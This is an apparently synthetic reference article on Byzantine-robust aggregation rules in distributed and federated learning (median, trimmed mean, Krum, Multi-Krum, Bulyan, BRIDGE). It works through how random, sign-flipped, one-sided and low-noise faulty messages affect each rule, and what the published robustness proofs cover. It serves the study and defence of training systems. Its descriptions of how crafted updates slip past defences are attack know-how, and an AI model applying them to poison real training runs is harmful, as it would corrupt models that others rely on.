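# Testing robust aggregation against weak attacks: what random faulty messages and fault-free runs show about a defence

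## Robust aggregation and the faults it is meant to withstand

Robust aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong or hostile messages. Each computer, or *worker*, computes a change to the model from its own share of the data. An *aggregation rule* combines the workers' messages into a single update, usually by taking their average. A robust rule replaces the average with something that a few bad messages cannot shift far, such as a median. These rules matter most where nobody can vouch for every machine, as when a company trains a model on its customers' phones or hospitals train a joint model without sharing their records.

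### What the workers send

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to lower a loss that measures the model's errors. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes many small steps the opposite way. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a gradient estimated from a random sample of the data.

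With a server in charge, the procedure runs in rounds, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out as follows. In round $t$ the server broadcasts the current parameters $x_t$ to $n$ workers. Worker $i$ computes a gradient estimate $v_i$ on its own data and sends it back. The server applies the aggregation rule $F$ and takes a step of size $\gamma_t$:

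$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(v_1, \dots, v_n)$$

The workers' messages here are gradients.

Federated learning keeps the server but leaves the data on users' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and gave two basic algorithms for it. In FedSGD, the simpler one, devices send gradients as above. In FedAvg, each device takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data and sends back the resulting model. The server then averages the models, giving more weight to devices with more data. The extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The survey *No Peek* (2018) describes a variant in which devices send only the difference between the new model and the old. Whether devices send the model or the difference doesn't matter for the rules below, because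 all devices in a round start from the same model, so subtracting it shifts every message and the output by the same amount.

Decentralised learning has no server. Each machine, or node, keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours in a network. In the algorithm of *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017), a node takes a weighted average of the models in its neighbourhood and then applies a gradient from its own data, which it does not share. A robust version replaces the averaging step. In *BRIDGE*, Yang and Bajwa (2019) have each node discard the most extreme values its neighbours report for each parameter, average the rest with its own value, and then take the gradient step. Since a node receives models only from its neighbours, its safety depends on the shape of the network as well as on the number of faulty nodes.

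### One worker against the average

A *Byzantine* worker is one that may send anything, by accident or by design. All other workers are honest. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The definition is deliberately wide and covers much more than crashes, after which a machine stops sending messages. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes, alongside attackers. Throughout, $n$ is the total number of workers and $f$ is the number that are Byzantine.

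Suppose two honest workers send 1 and 2 to be averaged with the value from a third, Byzantine worker. The third worker can make the average 100 by sending 297, because (1 + 2 + 297) / 3 = 100, or make it −50 by sending −153. For any target $u$, it multiplies $u$ by the number of workers and subtracts the sum of the others' values. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine worker can force any chosen output from any weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight. Giving more weight to trusted workers therefore does not help unless the suspect worker gets no weight at all.

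The median of the same three numbers is 2 when the bad worker sends 297 and 1 when it sends −153. The worker can still influence the result, but it can no longer push it outside the range of the honest values.

The attack is even easier without a server. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, describe a "lazy" node that ignores its neighbours and broadcasts the same vector in every round. When nodes try to agree by repeated averaging, they all converge to that vector. The lazy node needs no information about the others to cause this.

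### The main rules

Five rules recur in the literature. Each takes $n$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and returns one, and all except the median require $f$ as an input. In practice, the operator sets $f$ to a guess at the largest possible number of bad workers, since nobody knows the true number.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $k$ it returns the middle one of the $n$ values received:

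$$\mathrm{Med}_k = \mathrm{median}\{v_{1,k}, \dots, v_{n,k}\}$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean deletes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If $U_k$ is the set of workers whose values survive, then

$$\mathrm{TrMean}_k = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{i \in U_k} v_{i,k}$$

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The share of values trimmed at each end must be at least as large as the Byzantine share of workers and smaller than one half. Both rules need an honest majority, $n \ge 2f+1$, where $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine.

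Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, looks at whole vectors. A natural first idea is to choose the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. One of them sends something enormous, which drags the average of all the vectors far away, and the other sends exactly that displaced average. The average always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the second worker wins. Krum closes this route by ignoring distant vectors. With $N_i$ as the set of the $n-f-2$ vectors nearest to $v_i$, each worker gets a score, and Krum returns the vector with the lowest one:

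$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = v_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

In words, Krum returns the one message that sits most tightly among its near neighbours. It requires $n \ge 2f+3$.

Krum discards the work of all workers but one. Multi-Krum keeps more of it by averaging the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. If $S_m$ is the set of those vectors,

$$\mathrm{MultiKrum} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_m} v_i$$

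Definitions of Multi-Krum vary slightly. In the 2017 paper, it picks the $m$ vectors one at a time, running Krum again after each removal, and requires $n > 2f+m+2$. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) score the vectors only once, count one more neighbour in each score, and allow any $m$ up to $n-f$ as long as $n > 2f$. They also report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

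Bulyan combines the two approaches. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed it because a vector with many thousands of entries can lie close to the others overall while one entry is badly wrong. Bulyan first applies another robust rule, for instance Krum, over and over, setting aside the chosen vector each time until it has $n-2f$ of them. Then, for each parameter, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it. With $M_k$ as the set of selected vectors that supply those values,

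$$\mathrm{Bulyan}_k = \frac{1}{n-4f} \sum_{i \in M_k} v_{i,k}$$

Bulyan's second stage removes a vector's bad entry even if the first stage let the vector through, but Bulyan requires a much stricter condition, $n \ge 4f+3$. With twenty workers, the median and the trimmed mean tolerate nine Byzantine workers, Krum tolerates eight, and Bulyan tolerates only four.

### What a Byzantine worker might send

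These conditions set how many workers may misbehave. A test must also specify how they misbehave. This is the *attack model*, which covers what the Byzantine workers know, what they can do and what they send. The usual choices, from weakest to strongest, are these.

1. No fault. Every worker is honest, and the run measures only what the robust rule costs in accuracy or speed.
2. Random vector. The Byzantine worker draws its message at random, without regard to the honest messages or to the training task.
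3. Reversed gradient, or sign flip. The worker sends a gradient with every sign changed, so that its message points uphill. It needs nothing beyond its own data.
4. Flipped labels. The worker follows the protocol to the letter but on falsified data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues relabelled every digit $y$ on the bad machines as $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8.
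5. Crafted and colluding. The Byzantine workers know or estimate the honest messages and agree on vectors that do harm while looking ordinary.
6. Adaptive. The attacker also knows which defence is in use and tunes the messages against it.

The order follows the attacker's knowledge and effort. It need not match the damage, which depends on the rule under attack.

A sign-flipping worker can shift the output of a robust rule even when the rule discards its message. In *ByzFL*, a software library for such tests, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) take three honest vectors, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and add one sign-flipping worker. The trimmed mean with $f=1$ returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), while the honest average is (4, 5, 6). In each coordinate, the rule removes the negative value but must also remove the largest value, which is honest, so the output falls below the honest average.

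Flipped labels are harder to spot because the resulting gradients are moderate in size. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues with 40 machines, two of them Byzantine, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained by averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

Theorists usually assume the strong end of the list. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume an adversary that sees the data and code of the server and of every worker, and every message between them, before it chooses its own $f$ messages. It cannot alter the server, impersonate an honest worker or delay anyone's messages. For the adaptive case, González and colleagues take two known crafted attacks, each with a strength setting, and search for the setting that pushes the chosen rule's output furthest from the honest average.

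### Every message, and the messages tried

By definition, a Byzantine worker can send any message at all. Calling an aggregation rule Byzantine-robust is therefore a claim about every message such a worker could send, of which an experimenter tries only a few.

Suppose seven workers each send a single number. Five are honest and send 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 4.8, and the other two are Byzantine. The table gives each rule's output for two different pairs of Byzantine messages. Bulyan is omitted because it would need eleven workers.

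| Rule | Byzantine workers send 200 and 1176 | Both Byzantine workers send 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 200 | 5.7 |
| Median | 6 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Krum | 6 | 8 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=5$ | 4.8 | 7 |

Someone who tested only the wild pair would see it ruin the average while Multi-Krum recovered the honest average exactly. The modest pair barely changes the average, but it moves Krum's output to the largest honest value, because its two identical numbers form a tight cluster with the honest 8 and Krum's score favours tight clusters.

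Bareilles and colleagues express the universal claim as a single number, the robustness coefficient. For a given input, they divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest messages. This allows for *heterogeneity*, the degree to which honest workers' data, and so their messages, differ. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all possible inputs and all choices of which $n-f$ workers are honest, and the rule counts as robust if the coefficient is finite. For Krum in the table, the ratio is about 0.27 with the wild pair and 1.91 with the modest one. Tests give only lower bounds on the coefficient, however many inputs they cover. They can refute a claim of robustness or show that the damage is at least a certain size, but an upper bound requires a proof and holds only under that proof's assumptions.

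Full training runs have the same problem, and the attacker can also make a new choice in every round. *ByzFL* reports each rule's lowest accuracy over a set of attacks, which is a much better measure than accuracy under a single attack, but the user still chooses the attacks. In one demonstration, González and colleagues trained on highly heterogeneous data with ten honest workers and two Byzantine ones, applying two protective steps before the trimmed mean. This combination performed well under one of their optimised attacks but worse under the other two they tried.

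## What a random vector does to each aggregation rule

The harm a random vector does depends on both the aggregation rule and the size of the random numbers, as one worked example shows. The example was calculated for this reference from properties of the normal distribution, not from a training run. Its large-sample formulas are off by about 0.01 at the number of workers used.

Fifty workers ($n = 50$) train a model with $d$ parameters, and twelve of them ($f = 12$) are Byzantine. Each of the 38 honest workers sends the true gradient $g$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. In every round, each Byzantine worker draws every coordinate of its message afresh from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 200, the value that *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses in its tests. Where the size of the model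 matters, $d = 10{,}000$ and every entry of $g$ is 0.1 or −0.1. The gradient then has length 10 and the noise in one honest message has length about 100, so the honest messages are noisy gradients of the kind that small batches of data produce.

### The average

In coordinate $k$, the average of all fifty messages is

$$0.76\,g_k + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the noise} = \frac{\sqrt{38 \cdot 1^2 + 12 \cdot 200^2}}{50} \approx 13.9$$

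Nearly all of that noise comes from the Byzantine workers, who contribute $200\sqrt{12}/50$. Averaging only the 38 honest messages would give $g_k$ with noise of $1/\sqrt{38} \approx 0.16$, so the twelve random vectors multiply the noise by about 85 and cut the signal by about a quarter.

How bad this is for training depends on the learning rate. Suppose that the loss curves upwards equally in all directions, with curvature 1. A step of size $\gamma$ along the aggregate $F$ then changes the expected loss by

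$$-\gamma \, g \cdot \mathbb{E}[F] + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\lVert F \rVert^2$$

The first term is the progress, and the second is the increase in loss caused by the noise. With the average of the honest messages, the loss falls for any learning rate below 0.55, but with the average of all fifty messages, the learning rate has to stay below 0.00008, about 7,000 times smaller. Training with the average of all fifty is still possible in principle, but it would be too slow to be practical.

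### Krum and a limit on length

In practice, Krum will never choose one of these random vectors, because they are much farther from the honest vectors than the honest vectors are from each other. The difference between two honest messages has variance 1 + 1 in each coordinate, so their squared distance is about $2d$, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues. Between an honest vector and a random one, the variance per coordinate is 1 + 40,000 and the squared distance is about $40{,}001d$. Each score uses the $n - f - 2 = 36$ nearest neighbours. An honest vector has 37 honest companions, so its nearest neighbours are all honest and it scores about $72d$. A random vector scores about 1.44 million times $d$, which is 20,000 times as high.

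A simpler rule than Krum can also remove these faults. A server that deletes any vector longer than 1,000 removes all twelve faulty messages and no honest ones. This works because the length of a vector with many independent coordinates hardly varies. Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* shows that, for coordinates with variance 1, the length stays close to $\sqrt{d}$, give or take a constant that does not grow with $d$. With 10,000 parameters, honest messages have lengths of about 100, varying by about 0.7, and the random ones have lengths of about 20,000.

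Krum returns a single honest message, so its output has noise of about 1 per coordinate, compared with 0.16 for the honest average. Multi-Krum avoids the extra noise when it keeps $m = 38$ vectors, because the 38 honest workers have the lowest scores and the output is exactly their average.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. A random value drawn with standard deviation 200 is almost always far outside the honest values, and is about equally likely to fall above or below them. On average, six of the twelve random values land on each side, so their effects on the median cancel out.

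The random values rarely split evenly above and below. The number above has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12}/2 \approx 1.73$, and each extra value on one side moves the median by one place in the ranking of honest values. Near the middle of 38 normal values, neighbours are about 0.066 apart, so the random values shift the median by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Sampling noise gives the median of 38 honest values a standard deviation of about 0.20, and the two combined give 0.23.

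If the Byzantine workers agree to put all twelve values above the honest ones, the median moves up to the point that has 25 of the 38 honest values below it, about 0.41 above the true value. No other choice of twelve values can move it higher. The size of the values hardly matters, so 1 works as well as 1,000. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits this by staying within the spread of the honest values.

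The trimmed mean behaves in much the same way. When the Byzantine values are random, it removes about six of them and six honest values from each end. Uneven splits between the top and bottom add a spread of 0.13 to its own noise of 0.17. If all twelve Byzantine values are at the top, however, the twelve values removed from the bottom are all honest, and the mean of the remaining values is about 0.52 too high.

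The table compares how the rules respond to the random vectors. The last column gives the learning rate below which the expected loss still falls. Bulyan is missing because it would need 51 workers in total to tolerate twelve Byzantine ones.

| Rule | Noise per coordinate | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 honest messages | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Average of all 50 messages | 13.9 | 0.00008 |
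| Median | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Krum | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 38$ | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Every robust rule beats the plain average by a factor of at least 250, so this test can distinguish a robust rule from no defence. It can't rank the robust rules by robustness, because most of the differences between them reflect how efficiently each one uses the honest messages.

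The median can withstand random vectors without an honest majority. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (2020) studies outliers that fall symmetrically about zero and do not depend on the data. It attributes the success of several estimators against them, even when most of the sample is corrupt, to the behaviour of the median. In the worked example, 25 Byzantine workers out of 50 would be one more than the median's guarantee allows. They could drag the median as far as they like by placing their values on one side. If they send random vectors instead, the noise rises only to about 0.35, and the output leaves the honest range in about one coordinate out of 17 million. A random-vector test would therefore record a success at a fault level that the guarantee does not cover.

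### What adds up over many rounds

A shift of 0.41 is only about twice the sampling noise of 0.20, but the attacker can repeat it in the same direction every round, so it can add up to 41 over 100 rounds. Independent errors with a spread of 0.11 add up to only about 1.1 over the same period, because they partly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

The gradient grows as the model moves away from the minimum, so training counteracts the shifts. With curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the random shifts leave a parameter fluctuating around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.008. The one-sided shift holds it 0.41 away, where the true gradient offsets the shift. Lowering the learning rate reduces the fluctuation but not the 0.41 offset. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) proves more generally that stochastic gradient descent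 with unbiased noise converges at the standard rate, while a constant bias unrelated to the gradient stops it in a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the bias.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that the noise in honest gradients can hide small perturbations from a server that looks at each round separately, and that these perturbations still accumulate over many rounds.

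Adding workers does not help either. With 5,000 workers, of which 1,200 (still 24%) are Byzantine, the median's sampling noise falls to 0.02 and the effect of random placement to 0.011, but one-sided placement still shifts the median by 0.41. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that the squared error of the coordinate-wise median under worst-case contamination is of order $d \cdot \max(1/n, \varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated share. Adding workers reduces $1/n$ but not $\varepsilon^2$. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) makes the same point about the Tukey median, another median for vectors. Its error in large samples depends mainly on the greatest bias that contamination can cause. A random-vector test measures spread but not that bias.

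The factor $d$ in the formula comes from the number of coordinates that an attacker can push at once. Random vectors get little benefit from this, because two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions are nearly at right angles. Vershynin shows that the cosine of the angle between them is typically of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, which for 10,000 parameters is 0.01, or an angle of about 89.4 degrees. A random vector of length 20,000 therefore moves the model only about 200 units along the gradient, and is as likely to move it the right way as the wrong way. In the plain average, twelve of them contribute about 13.9 along the gradient, compared with 4,800 for twelve vectors of the same length that all point directly against it.

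The contrast is smaller for the median. Every gradient entry in the example has size 0.1. An attacker who knows the gradient's signs can place all twelve values on the opposite side in each coordinate, which turns an entry of 0.1 into about −0.31. The update then points uphill in all 10,000 coordinates. If the values are placed at random, the expected entry stays almost exactly 0.1.

### Loud and quiet random vectors

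Smaller random vectors would get past the defences. If the Byzantine workers draw their coordinates with standard deviation 1, like the honest noise, instead of 200, their vectors have almost the same length as honest ones, and Krum can barely distinguish the two.

But the random messages no longer do much harm, even to the plain average. They contribute $\sqrt{12}/50 \approx 0.07$ per coordinate to its noise, which totals 0.14. The main loss is that the signal shrinks to $0.76g$, because twelve of the fifty messages contain no gradient. A higher learning rate can make up for most of that. At the best learning rate for each, a step along this average lowers the expected loss by 19% less than a step along the honest average. Baruch and colleagues note that a little random noise is even known to help stochastic gradient descent converge, and they suggest that this led earlier work to assume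 that a harmful attack must be large.

The attacker therefore has little room between large random vectors, which are easy to reject, and small ones, which mostly dilute the update. The noise that random vectors add to the average grows in proportion to their size, so if the server deletes everything longer than twice the honest length, those that remain can add at most about 0.14 per coordinate. Krum can reject random vectors much closer to the honest length. Random vectors only 10% longer than the honest noise lie at a squared distance of $2.21d$ from an honest vector, compared with $2d$ between two honest vectors. With 10,000 parameters the gap is 2,100, while the squared distance between two honest vectors varies by only about 280. Real gradients are less regular, particularly when workers hold different data, so the separation would be less sharp.

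Some defences shrink long vectors to a permitted length rather than delete them. A long random vector then has the same mild effect as a short one.

Krum has trouble with random vectors that have less noise than honest ones. If the Byzantine coordinates have standard deviation 0.5, the squared distance from a Byzantine vector to an honest one is about $1.25d$, less than the $2d$ between two honest vectors, because the Byzantine vector has less noise. The squared distance between two Byzantine vectors is smaller still, at $0.5d$. A Byzantine vector therefore scores about $37d$, against $63d$ for an honest one, so Krum selects a Byzantine message in almost every round. That message contains no gradient information, so training stalls.

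Silent workers could have the same effect. When a worker sends nothing, the server that Blanchard and colleagues describe substitutes a vector of zeros, and in the example Krum would select one of these twelve vectors in every round. The proof for Krum excludes such cases because, for these values of $n$ and $f$, it assumes that the gradient is more than 23.6 times as long as the honest noise. Here the noise is ten times as long as the gradient. Still, in this setting Krum rejects every random vector with standard deviation 200 and fails completely when the standard deviation is 0.5. Multi-Krum with $m = 38$ does better, since it would average the twelve small faulty vectors with 26 honest ones and keep about two thirds of the signal.

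Very small random values also affect the median, because they cluster around zero and pull its output toward zero. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the median's signal drops to about 61%, but its noise drops too, and a higher learning rate compensates for the smaller output.

### Where the argument breaks down

The dilemma depends on having many dimensions. With a single parameter, a random value with standard deviation 200 lands within two honest standard deviations of the truth about 0.8% of the time. With twelve such values per round, at least one lands that close in about 9% of rounds. With ten parameters, the chance that a given vector lands that close in every coordinate is about $10^{-21}$. Directions also behave differently in low dimensions. Vershynin notes that two random lines in a plane meet at an average angle of 45 degrees, far from a right angle. Random faults are still not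 dangerous on a small problem, because a value that passes by luck lies near the honest ones and the errors still cancel over the rounds.

A limit on vector length does not catch a fault that randomises only one parameter of a very large model. In a model with a billion parameters, a value of about 200 in one entry adds about 0.6 to the length of the vector, which is less than the ordinary variation of 0.7. Averaging then adds the full noise of 13.9 to that parameter in every round. A coordinate-wise rule, such as the median, handles this fault easily.

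The cancellation also depends on a mean of zero. If the random values have a mean and standard deviation of 200, about ten of the twelve land above the honest values and the median shifts by 0.27 in every round. A programmer could cause a similar shift by accident, because random number generators commonly return values between 0 and 1. Filling the Byzantine vectors with such numbers shifts the median by about 0.22, always upwards. Reusing one random vector in every round, as the lazy node does, has a similar effect, because the shift in each coordinate keeps its sign and adds up. All of these faults ignore the honest messages, and a paper could fairly describe any of them as random. The phrase "random vectors" is therefore not enough to describe a test, because the result also depends on the mean and size of the values and on whether they are redrawn each round.

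Random vectors move the parameters much further in decentralised learning, because nodes exchange models instead of gradients. When a server averages gradients and the learning rate is 0.01, noise of 13.9 in the average moves each parameter by about 0.14. When nodes average models, the noise isn't multiplied by a learning rate, so each parameter moves by the full 13.9.

Small random vectors also become harmful when machines exchange models. Suppose all fifty machines exchange models and take plain averages, and the twelve Byzantine ones send random models with mean zero. The factor of 0.76 then applies to the parameters rather than to a single step. Without further training, ten rounds would shrink every parameter to about 6% of its value. If training continues with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters settle at about 4% of their correct values. The same shrinkage occurs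 in FedAvg when a faulty device sends a random model, but not when it sends a random change to the current model.

A robust rule can prevent this if the random models stand out from the honest ones, as they usually do in published tests. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) has Byzantine agents send models whose entries have a standard deviation of 100. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard deviation of 1 on a ring of 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine. Basil, one of the defences it tests, has each node pick the received model with the lowest loss on its own data, and it rejected every random model.

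Its accuracy still collapsed, because of much smaller random errors that no one had sent on purpose. Sinha and colleagues also added channel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every model in transit, and Basil's accuracy declined in much the same way when they removed the Byzantine nodes. Each node builds its model from a noisy copy of an earlier one, so the noise accumulates from node to node. Near a minimum its variance settles at about

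$$v^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta h}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the channel noise, $q$ the number of models that a node averages, $\eta$ the learning rate and $h$ the curvature of the loss. The learning rate stands in the denominator. Noise in gradients fades as the learning rate falls, whereas noise in models builds up, because smaller training steps correct less of it. In these experiments the learning rate fell from 0.03 to about 0.002 over 500 rounds. With $q = 1$, as in Basil, and $h = 1$, the accumulated noise rises from about 0.04 to 0.16, sixteen times the noise of a single transmission. FedSharp, the method that the paper proposes, averages 33 models at each node, among other measures. On MNIST it reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy with random or crafted models from the Byzantine nodes, where Basil reached 29.4% to 38.1%.

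## What worst-case proofs cover

Many robust aggregation rules come with a theorem that covers every message a Byzantine worker could send, including crafted ones. The usual defence of a weak experiment, such as one with random vectors, is that it only illustrates what the theorem has already proved. This reasoning is sound where the theorem's assumptions hold, but even there the theorem may guarantee less than the word "robust" suggests.

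### Krum's resilience condition

The theorem for Krum by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that honest messages are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient $g$. A rule $F$ is *$(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient*, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees, if the following holds whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

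The second, third and fourth moments of $F$ must also stay within limits set by the moments of an honest gradient. The inequality keeps the average update pointing downhill, and the moment limits stop rare, very large outputs from undoing the progress. The definition covers crafted attacks, because Byzantine messages may depend on the honest ones.

Krum meets it if $2f + 2 < n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

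Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance per parameter, so $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical length of the noise in one honest gradient. The worked example above, with $\eta = 23.6$, misses the condition by a factor of 236. Noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so each worker would need batches about 56,000 times as large to meet the condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be safe, although the theorem is then no evidence of that. Even with $f = 0$, when Krum always returns an honest message, the condition requires a gradient ten times as long as the noise.

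The condition also gets harder to meet as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum and the noise from random batches usually doesn't. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measures the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 training steps at several batch sizes, and compares it with the limits for Multi-Krum and a related rule, MDA. The limits tighten as $f$ grows, and where the measured ratio exceeds a rule's limit, an adversary can break that rule's guarantee.

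Where the condition holds, Xie and colleagues conclude that training converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. For a neural network, such a point may not give a good model. They also prove that Krum fails if the faulty entries can be in different workers' messages for different parameters, because Krum returns one worker's entire message and every message may then contain a faulty entry.

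### Error relative to the honest spread

Later definitions make no assumption about how honest gradients are distributed. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proposes one such criterion and criticises earlier proofs that need the noise to vanish or its variance to be known in advance. The version in general use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule is *$(f,\kappa)$-robust* if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them with average $\bar{x}_S$,

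$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

The robustness coefficient of Bareilles and colleagues is the smallest $\kappa$ for which the squared error is always at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest messages.

Assumptions come back in when the definition has to yield a result about training. Allouah and colleagues assume a smooth loss and full gradients, computed on all of a worker's data in every round. They also assume that the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean never exceeds $G^2$. After $T$ rounds, the server returns the model from the round with the shortest aggregate, and that model satisfies

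$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}{T}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average honest loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest value and $L$ its smoothness constant. More rounds remove the last term but not $4\kappa G^2$.

By the account of Bareilles and colleagues, nobody had proved Multi-Krum robust in this sense before their 2026 paper. With $m = n-f$, they show that

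$$\frac{4f}{n-2f}\;\le\;\kappa^*\;\le\;\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

with the lower bound holding for $n > 3f$. For 50 workers and 12 Byzantine ones, this puts the coefficient between 1.85 and 5.49. Their range for Krum is 1.71 to 8.52, and no rule can get below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.46. The upper bound favours Multi-Krum, but the ranges overlap, so it is still open which of the two is more robust in the worst case. The exact coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all messages) are open too.

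The lower bound for Multi-Krum comes from an explicit attack. In it, 26 honest workers send 0, 12 honest workers send −1, and 12 Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum discards the −1s and averages the rest. It returns 0.32 when the honest average is −0.32, so a rule with a proof of robustness can return an update with the wrong sign.

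A coefficient of 5.49 allows an error of up to 2.3 times the honest spread. In the noisy worked example, where the spread is about 100 and the gradient has length 10, the theorem would allow an error of up to 234. Even a rule with the best possible coefficient could not guarantee an error below 68. The bound is therefore useful for a single round only when the honest spread is small compared with the length of the gradient.

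### What identical data buy

Honest messages agree most closely when every worker's data come from the same distribution, and several of the strongest results depend on this. Suppose each of $n$ workers has $N$ examples and a share $\varepsilon$ of the workers is Byzantine. Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean then reaches an error of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}$$

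up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order. The median adds a term of order $1/N$ but needs weaker assumptions. As in the worked example, more workers do not reduce the attacker's contribution, here $\varepsilon/\sqrt{N}$. More data per worker does, because the honest gradients then move closer together.

With heterogeneous data, more examples per worker do not eliminate the error, because the server cannot distinguish a Byzantine worker from an honest one with unusual data. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that no method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $(f/n)G^2$. They reach that order by replacing each message with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours before applying a rule such as Krum. An experiment or theorem in which data is split evenly at random among workers therefore covers only the easy case. All these results also assume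 that at most $f$ workers are Byzantine, and no longer apply if there are more.

### BRIDGE's theorem and its neural network

BRIDGE, the decentralised method of Yang and Bajwa, shows how far a theorem and an experiment can drift apart within one paper. Theorem 1 of the 2019 version assumes the following:

- All nodes draw their data independently from the same distribution.
- The loss is bounded over the training data and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate everywhere and so has a single minimum. Its gradient changes at a limited rate.
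- At most $b$ nodes are Byzantine, and the operator has set the trimming to match.
- The network has spare links. After removing the Byzantine nodes and up to $b$ further incoming links at each honest node, there must still be a group of at least $b+1$ nodes that can each reach every other node.
- Step sizes shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

Under these assumptions, the honest nodes' models converge to one another as the number of rounds goes to infinity. As the number of examples per node also goes to infinity, they converge to the minimum of the expected loss, with probability approaching 1.

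The proof handles arbitrary messages in one step, whether the Byzantine node sent noise or a carefully chosen number. If a Byzantine value survives the trimming, each trimmed end must contain at least one honest value, so the surviving value lies between two honest values. The proof rewrites it as a weighted average of those two and uses only honest values from then on.

The rest of the proof needs the other assumptions. The weights can differ from parameter to parameter, so the combined update approximates the gradient of the expected loss only if the honest nodes' losses match. They match when the nodes have identical data distributions and unlimited data. Strong convexity then ensures that each update brings the model closer to the minimum.

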